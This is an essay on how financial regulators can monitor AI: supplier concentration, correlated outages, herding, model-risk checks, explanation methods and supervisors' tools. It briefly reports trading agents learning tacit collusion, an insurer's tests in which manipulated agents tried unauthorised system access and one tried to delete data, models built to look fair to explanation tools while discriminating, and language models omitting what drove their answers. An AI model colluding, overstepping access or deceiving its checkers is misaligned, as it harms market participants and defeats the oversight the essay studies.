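A list of each firm's suppliers can miss a dependence that the firms share. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 30 buy a research tool from one supplier, another 25 buy compliance software from a second, and another 20 buy a trading assistant from a third. The largest supplier appears to serve 30% of the firms. But if all three products send their queries to the same language model, 75% of the firms depend on that model, and many may not know it. If only 12 of those 75 firms use it for work that cannot wait a day, an outage would inconvenience all 75 but endanger only the 12. A regulator needs both numbers, and no single firm can provide either.

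The IMF staff therefore wanted authorities to ask firms for regular maps of the data, models and infrastructure behind their AI. They noted that existing rules require firms to consider the combined effect of their models but not their shared data. The EU has gone further than most on suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers, many fund managers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. EU authorities combine the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The IMF staff had warned in 2024 that the definition of a critical supplier should be broad enough to cover the use of common AI models.

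Adrian also wanted minimum resilience standards for key suppliers. A financial regulator can impose these indirectly, by making firms demand audit rights, incident reports and exit terms in their contracts, or directly, if the law gives it power over the supplier. The indirect route is weak when a small fund negotiates with a very large technology company. It fails with open-weight models, which a firm can download and run itself, often without a contract. Running its own copy of a model lets a firm keep working if the developer's service goes down, but doesn't protect it from mistakes shared with other firms, because every copy has the same flaws.

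Adrian next asked for plans for "correlated outages", in which many firms lose a service at once. IMF staff compared the failure of a dominant AI supplier to the failure of a clearing house. The comparison fits what could happen if trading came to depend on one supplier, but it doesn't fit today's uses. Cheng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's outages reduced trading volume, but the outages have caused no known market disruption. Still, outages are common enough to plan for, since major cloud services had about 205 hours of critical disruptions in 2023, up from about 134 in 2022.

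A backup plan that works for one firm may fail when every firm uses it. If all 75 firms in the example name the same backup model, it would receive all their traffic on the day the first model failed. The backup may also give different answers, so each firm would have to test it in advance. Regulators can compare plans to find backups that many firms share, then run joint exercises in which firms have to work without the service. For critical tasks, a slower manual process is often the safer fallback.

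Adrian warned that regulators could create the concentration they fear. If their rules implicitly favour a few approved AI suppliers, or push firms towards similar tools, more firms will fail or err together. Approval makes a supplier the easy choice, because a compliance officer has less to explain if an approved model goes wrong. His own minimum standards could have the same effect, because large suppliers can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones. He said authorities must balance the two risks but did not say how. Regulators could publish the standard and let any supplier show that it complies, with stricter requirements only for suppliers on which much of the system depends. They could then check the supplier map each year for signs that the standard is driving out smaller suppliers.

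### Looking for herding and collusion

A regulator could combine the trader identifiers with the register of models to test for herding and for collusion, in which traders keep profits high by holding back from competing. In June, Adrian warned that trading agents might collude without the authorities noticing, but he did not describe the evidence, which comes almost entirely from simulations.

The IMF staff cited Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024), who built a simulated market in which a few traders have information about an asset's true value. Each trader is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which tries actions and repeats the profitable ones. The algorithms cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade cautiously. As a result, prices adjusted less to their information, and each algorithm earned more than it would have under competition.

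The trading algorithms came to collude in two ways. When there was little random trading, an unusual price was a sign that one of them had traded too aggressively. The others responded by trading aggressively too, which wiped out profits for a while and made restraint worthwhile. When there was a lot of random trading, they couldn't punish each other this way, but they became cautious anyway. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm treated it as a mistake and rarely tried it again. A regulator who looked only for punishments would miss this second kind of collusion.

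Fan, Pelger and Yu studied manipulation among trading algorithms in work that was still forthcoming when the IMF staff cited it. Pelger was also an external adviser on the IMF chapter. In their study, one well-informed algorithm holds an eighth of the market's buying power, and between one and twelve uninformed algorithms share the rest equally. All of them learn from one another's actions. The informed trader is most likely to start a trend that the others feed, creating a small bubble, when there are two uninformed traders, even though each of them has more than three times its buying power. As the number of uninformed traders grows, manipulation gets harder and the price moves closer to the asset's true value. But if twelve funds all relied on the same model, the market might behave as if it had far fewer traders, which is a good reason for regulators to record which model each fund uses.

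Both simulations show only that such behaviour is possible. Their algorithms learn by playing the same game repeatedly, while real markets have changing participants and rules. A language model arrives already trained, so it might collude sooner or not at all. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products, and the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. But these agents were selling goods, and securities markets have many more competitors and much more noise.

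The evidence on herding is more reassuring than Adrian's warnings suggest. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve (2025) repeated a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than people had, and so herded less, but they could be led to herd when the instructions told them to maximise profit. The experiment tests only imitation. A hundred funds that ask the same model about the same news could all get the same answer and sell at once without copying one another.

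A regulator could test whether shared AI models make funds trade alike by comparing funds that share a model with similar funds that don't. If trades in the first group became more alike after bad news than trades in the second, and this difference appeared only after the first group adopted the model, shared AI would be a plausible cause. Outages offer another test, since the similarity should fade when the model is unavailable. Collusion is harder to establish, because wide spreads and cautious trading have many innocent explanations. Even a clear finding might not lead to a penalty, because competition law in the United States and the EU generally requires some agreement or contact between firms. A regulator might instead have to change the market's design or attract more independent traders.

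### What the FSB adds

The FSB has done more than Adrian to turn these concerns into measurements. In July 2024 Knot described its work on AI as "purely analytical". In a report that November, the FSB identified four main weaknesses that AI could amplify: reliance on shared suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and poor models or governance. It also asked authorities to improve their monitoring. In its October 2025 report, the FSB proposed specific indicators, several of which go well beyond Adrian's general call for data on adoption, dependencies and exposures.

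| What a regulator wants to know | Indicator the FSB proposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many important services depend on one supplier? | Number of critical AI services that a single supplier, or closely connected suppliers, support | Firms judge for themselves what is critical |
| How much of the system is exposed? | Number of systemically important firms, and share of the sector's assets, relying on outside AI for critical operations | Ignores how good the backups are |
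| Could firms switch? | Cost and time of switching; relative price and performance of rival services | Similar test scores don't guarantee similar behaviour in a firm's own work |
| Might firms trade alike? | Number of firms using each common pre-trained model or data source | Firms can use one model for very different strategies |
| Do people still decide? | Degree of autonomy of AI in key markets | Firms may define human oversight generously |

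The supplier indicators are the most developed, because they build on a toolkit for managing third-party risk that the FSB published in December 2023. The toolkit also covers suppliers' own suppliers, so a regulator could use it to find the shared model in the example of the 100 firms. The FSB said it had only indirect indicators of correlated trading. No direct measure of how AI models interact was available, and few authorities had tried to collect any data on it. The FSB recommended working with academics and cited the research on ChatGPT's outages as an early example. Adrian asked supervisors in July 2026 to "map correlation risks", but without direct measures, nobody yet knows how to do this well.

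The FSB has treated nonbanks' data mostly as a separate problem from AI. A task force it announced in July 2025 began with borrowing and trading in government bond markets, where hedge funds are prominent. That work could show which firms hold dangerous positions, but not whether those firms use the same model.

In June 2026 the FSB published a draft of 12 sound practices for firms adopting AI, and its consultation asked for further case studies, "particularly for nonbanks" (FSB, 2026). The final version came out in October, as Lai reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). In its guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervisors, although they are not new international standards, and advised firms to keep a central inventory of their AI. If firms do so, disclosure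 becomes much easier, because a regulator can ask for an extract from the inventory. Hedge funds and proprietary trading firms have the least reason to keep one unless a securities regulator requires it, because they have no bank supervisor to press them.

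## Supervising opaque models and building regulators' own AI skills

An inventory lets a regulator see which models a firm uses, but not how well they work. Adrian said in Sintra that supervisors must understand a model well enough to assess "governance, risk controls, fairness, robustness, and resilience", though they don't need every technical detail. In his view, someone must also be accountable for the outcome.

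This is a sensible standard. Few bank directors could follow the mathematics of older risk models either, and a supervisor can learn a lot about a model from how it performs. But Adrian didn't specify any tests or a pass mark, and he doubted that the standard would work in practice once AI agents make the decisions.

He didn't elaborate, but an agent is harder to check than a conventional lending model. The conventional model turns an application into one number, which a bank can compare with what borrowers later do. An agent might choose which documents to request, which databases to search and what interest rate to offer, and might choose differently for the next applicant. Adrian also expected generative AI to change the decision process on its own, so the process might change within months of a bank approving it.

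The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes measuring agents' performance as an active area of research, because firms must judge each action an agent takes as well as the result. The final version includes a warning from a large life insurer, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

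### Turning the standard into checks

Adrian left the steps to others. Existing guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used) contains most of them, and a supervisor could ask firms to take them in this order:

1. List the models, with the purpose, owner, data, supplier and version of each.
2. Rank them by what an error would cost. A neural network that sorts the mail can wait, but a simple formula that approves $1 billion of loans can't.
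3. Have people who did not build the important models validate them.
4. Test those models in conditions worse than any in their training data.
5. Name a senior person who answers for each model's results.
6. Make sure that someone can switch the model off and that the firm can carry on without it.

Firms do most of this work and supervisors check a sample, so the ranking determines where a small supervisory team spends its time. It also affects how much explanation to demand. The FSB accepts less explainable models for some fraud detection, where they predict better, but wants more explanation where a model's output strongly influences credit or insurance decisions.

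### A lending model trained on good years

Adrian's central question about AI in lending was how these systems perform in a credit downturn. He gave no figures, so the figures below are invented.

A bank uses an AI model to approve 10,000 loans of $100,000 each. The training data come from years of low unemployment, and the model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default. Then a recession starts and 6% default. The bank loses half of each defaulted loan.

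| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in default | 200 | 600 |
| Amount in default | $20 million | $60 million |
| Loss | $10 million | $30 million |

If the bank had priced the loans to earn $20 million before defaults, it would go from an expected profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million.

Developers usually test a model by holding back a random part of their data and checking the model's predictions against it. This test would not have revealed the problem. The held-back loans come from the same good years, so about 2% of them default and the model passes.

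A test of how well the model ranks borrowers could miss it too. Suppose the model predicts defaults of 1% among the safer half of borrowers and 3% among the riskier half, but the actual rates in the recession are 3% and 9%. The riskier half accounts for three-quarters of the defaults in both cases. The model has ranked the two groups correctly but understated the losses by two-thirds.

The easiest check that would have worked is to look at the dates in the training data. If defaults never rose above 2.5% in any of those years, the data contain no evidence about recessions, and a validator can point this out without knowing anything else about how the model works. Testing the model on loans from an earlier recession would measure the error directly, but the necessary records may not exist if the model relies on a new kind of data, such as spending tracked by a phone app. An older, simpler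 model built on data from a full economic cycle might have predicted 5%, and a difference that large would need explaining.

A stress test helps if the bank interprets the result correctly. Suppose the bank enters a sharp rise in unemployment into its model and the predicted defaults barely change. The borrowers could be safe, but more likely the training data contained too little unemployment for the model to learn its effect. The bank should then assume that defaults triple and check whether it can absorb a $30 million loss.

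Monitoring is the last check to catch the error. If the bank makes the loans evenly over ten months and stops after four because arrears are rising, it has lent $400 million and loses $12 million. But if every bank stops lending at the first sign of arrears, they deepen the recession. The earlier checks are better because, like a margin buffer, they shift caution to good times.

These checks do sometimes keep a model from being deployed. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. In tests, the model didn't consistently outperform the bank's existing one, and its training data didn't resemble the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

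### What explanations can and cannot establish

None of those checks requires an explanation of any single decision. "Post-hoc" methods explain a decision after the model has made it. A common method, Shapley values, takes the gap between one prediction and the average prediction and assigns part of it to each of the model's inputs. If the average predicted risk is 2% and one applicant's is 5%, the method might attribute 2 percentage points of the gap to high debts and 1.5 to a short job history, and subtract 0.5 for savings. It calculates each number by measuring how the prediction changes when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

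Explanations like these help a bank tell rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision, as US law requires. They can also expose a model that relies on something it shouldn't, such as a postcode that stands in for race. But an explanation can accurately describe how a model made a prediction even when the prediction is bad. In the recession example, it might correctly show that the model rated a borrower safe because of a steady job, even if that rating was wrong.

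Explanations can also be wrong about the model itself. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, warns that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. When two inputs move together, as income and savings often do, a method may divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily. Models can also be built to deceive these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but looked harmless under both kinds of method. The methods probe a model with artificial cases, which these models could recognise and treat fairly while discriminating against real people. A supervisor therefore can't rely on explanations that a firm produces about its own model.

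Language models can write fluent reasons for their decisions, which makes the problem worse. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models by giving them examples in which the right answer was always listed first. The models often followed the pattern but almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. An agent's activity log is therefore good evidence of what the agent did but weak evidence of why it did it.

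The FSB recommends keeping such logs, combining several explanation methods, and adding "compensating controls" where explanations remain poor. These include tighter limits on what the model may do, comparison with rival models, and closer human review. If the remaining risk is more than the firm is willing to take, the firm should consider a simpler model, even one that performs worse. Adrian's standard gives supervisors no course of action when nobody can understand a model well enough, and the FSB's recommendations provide one.

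### Who answers for the model

A bank that buys a model is still responsible for the loans it makes with it. The difficulty is usually in assigning responsibility within the bank, where the developers, the lending department and the officer who approves the loan can all blame one another. Naming one senior person in advance settles who is responsible, provided that person has the power to stop the model.

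Human approval can also become a formality. An officer who reviews 200 AI-recommended loans in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the officer agrees with the model 99% of the time, the model may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading the applications. The bank could find out which by including a few applications with known errors, and a supervisor could ask for the results.

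Switching off a lending model is simpler than switching off a trading algorithm, because it leaves no half-finished hedges. But the bank then needs another way to approve loans, and staff who haven't assessed an application unaided for years may be out of practice. The FSB's final report lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT.

### Model-risk guidance in late 2026

The main US reference on managing model risk for 15 years was guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and gives them more room to fit their practices to their own risks. Under the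 OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a handbook that covered AI.

The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that it still applies to other AI. At a large bank, it would probably cover the lending model in the example. If the bank gave the same decisions to an agent, they would be harder to check, and the guidance would no longer cover them. The agencies have a point that detailed guidance on agents would soon be out of date, and they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. Examiners can presumably still object to unsafe practices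 under broader banking law. But US guidance now offers the least help with the systems that made Adrian doubt his own standard.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority issued its model-risk principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The authority asks banks to identify and classify models, govern them, develop them soundly, validate them independently and limit the damage when they fail. These steps are close to the sequence above. Canada's bank supervisor completed a broader guideline in September 2025. It covers AI explicitly but does not take effect until May 2027.

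Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most national guidance only implies a need for explainability, for example by expecting boards to understand models. Firms would struggle to meet that expectation with complex AI. The researchers would let firms accept less explainability in return for better performance, with safeguards. For models that set a bank's capital, one safeguard is a floor. Suppose the standard formula requires $80 million of capital for a set of loans and an AI model calculates $40 million. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard amount, the level that Basel III applies to a bank's models as a whole, the bank must hold $58 million. The floor limits the harm from a bad model even if nobody can explain it, but it also reduces how much capital a bank can save by using a good one.

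IOSCO has moved from principles towards methods. Its 2021 guidance told regulators to expect brokers and asset managers to put senior managers in charge of AI, test it continuously, employ people able to challenge it, oversee suppliers, inform clients and control data quality. Its March 2025 consultation report, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, mainly described how firms use AI and what could go wrong. In May 2026, IOSCO published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, which inspectors can use on visits. The toolkit has sample questions for firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and calls for inventories, logs of AI outputs and plans for AI failures, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026). Unlike the US guidance, it covers generative and agentic AI.

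The FSB's practices are for firms and IOSCO's toolkit is for supervisors, so they complement each other, but neither is binding. Both are far more detailed than anything Adrian wrote about model risk. In July he asked for "strong safeguards" around it, and in the 2024 GFSR chapter the call for model-risk guidance came mainly from market participants, who expected regulators to provide it.

### Supervisors' own tools and staff

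Regulators need staff who can use all this. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report that 54% of the 148 supervisors in a December 2025 study said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools. One organisation behind the article, Digital Transformation Solutions, runs a technology platform for governments and so has an interest in finding a skills gap, but supervisors have little reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings.

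In 2023, 79% of financial authorities in advanced economies and 54% in emerging and developing ones used supervisory technology (SupTech) of any kind, according to the Cambridge SupTech Lab. Fernández and colleagues report that in 2025 only 2% of supervisors had generative AI in sustained use, while another 16% reported limited deployment and 16% were running pilots. They also cite a Cambridge survey in which about 28% of supervisors reported using agentic AI, including in pilots.

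In July, Adrian gave examples of what SupTech can do. Authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan use machine learning to find anomalies in securities and derivatives data. The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada use language analysis on supervisory reports and consumer complaints. Fernández and colleagues report that Italy's securities regulator has a tool that cut the time for checking green bond documents for misleading claims from four hours to ten minutes. They give no error rate, which a supervisor would want to know before copying the tool.

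Even an accurate tool can create work. Suppose a system screens a million trades, of which 100 are manipulative. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate trades. Staff then receive about 10,000 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred point to manipulation. The system has narrowed the search about a hundredfold, but people still have to sort the alerts, and they need enough skill to know when the system has stopped working.

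Adrian endorsed the principle that AI should "augment supervisory judgment, not replace it". He warned that supervisors who rely too much on automated output could develop blind spots, especially under stress. A warning system trained in calm years has the same flaw as the bank's lending model, and both could fail at the same time. Supervisors should put their own tools through the checks they demand of banks. Securities regulators seem to share the principle. IOSCO surveyed 49 authorities in early 2025. Only 4% named staff redundancy as a barrier to SupTech, while 86% rated cyber and data security a high or critical barrier, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026).

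Adrian accepted that AI might ease staff shortages but noted that it also requires expertise that is scarce, particularly in emerging markets. He suggested drawing on specialised outside institutions. Universities and other authorities are the safest choice, since a consultancy that reviews a bank's model may later want that bank as a client. An authority also needs at least a few experts of its own to judge the outsiders' work.

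Regulators with few AI specialists can also share tools. The FSB reports that the BIS is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia on Project Noor, a prototype that would let supervisors examine banks' models independently. Supervisors would then rely less on firms' own explanations, but the methods would still have the limits described above.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's more ambitious plan

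The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann want authorities to go much further. In a November 2024 VoxEU column, they argued that authorities should develop their own AI engines, link them to those of private firms and other authorities, set up lending facilities that start automatically, and form partnerships with the private sector. They feared that central banks would otherwise act too late. The Money and Banking commentary raised the same concern and also favoured automatic lending.

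The links are the most original part. Through them, a central bank's system could query each firm's system about what the firm would sell if prices fell 10% and margin requirements doubled. If five firms would each sell $2 billion and the market could normally absorb $4 billion, the central bank would have found a problem that no single firm could see. This would partly provide the map of correlation risks that Adrian wants.

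But a firm's system might give the answer that attracts the least attention, or behave differently in a real crash. Firms could learn from the questions what worries the central bank, and hackers would gain a new target. Authorities could start by sending firms the same scenarios in an ordinary stress test, have people check the answers, and automate the exchange only if the answers prove reliable.

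Automatic lending fits Adrian's principle less well. People would still exercise judgement when they write the rule, but they could not easily correct it during a crash they had not foreseen. Adrian's approach is slower but lets them make corrections during the crash. Since nobody has shown that AI has caused a crash, the skills and the shared scenarios look worth paying for now, but the automatic lending does not.

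### Cyber defence

Supervisors need technical staff for cyber defence too. In July Adrian recommended higher expectations for firms' resilience, system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks, better sharing of information about threats and defences, and investment in defensive AI. He was concerned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers. IOSCO is also looking at whether firms now need to assess and fix weaknesses more continuously, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026).

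A useful exercise would simulate an attack on many firms at once through software they share. It could test who decides to disconnect a system, how firms communicate if their email is down, and how long payments can continue by slower means. Information sharing matters most for small firms, which can't afford the best defences. Adrian feared attackers would target them for that weakness. Firms often hesitate to report an attack for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, so authorities can help by removing names before passing on the technical details.

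Most central banks already use or plan to use generative AI to detect and respond to threats, according to a BIS survey that Adrian cited. He wanted defensive AI to operate "within clear guardrails", which makes sense because security software can itself cause outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them at banks. A defensive agent that can disconnect a payment system could do similar damage by mistake. A bank should therefore let the agent raise alarms freely but require a person's approval for any step that would interrupt a critical service, unless waiting would clearly be worse.
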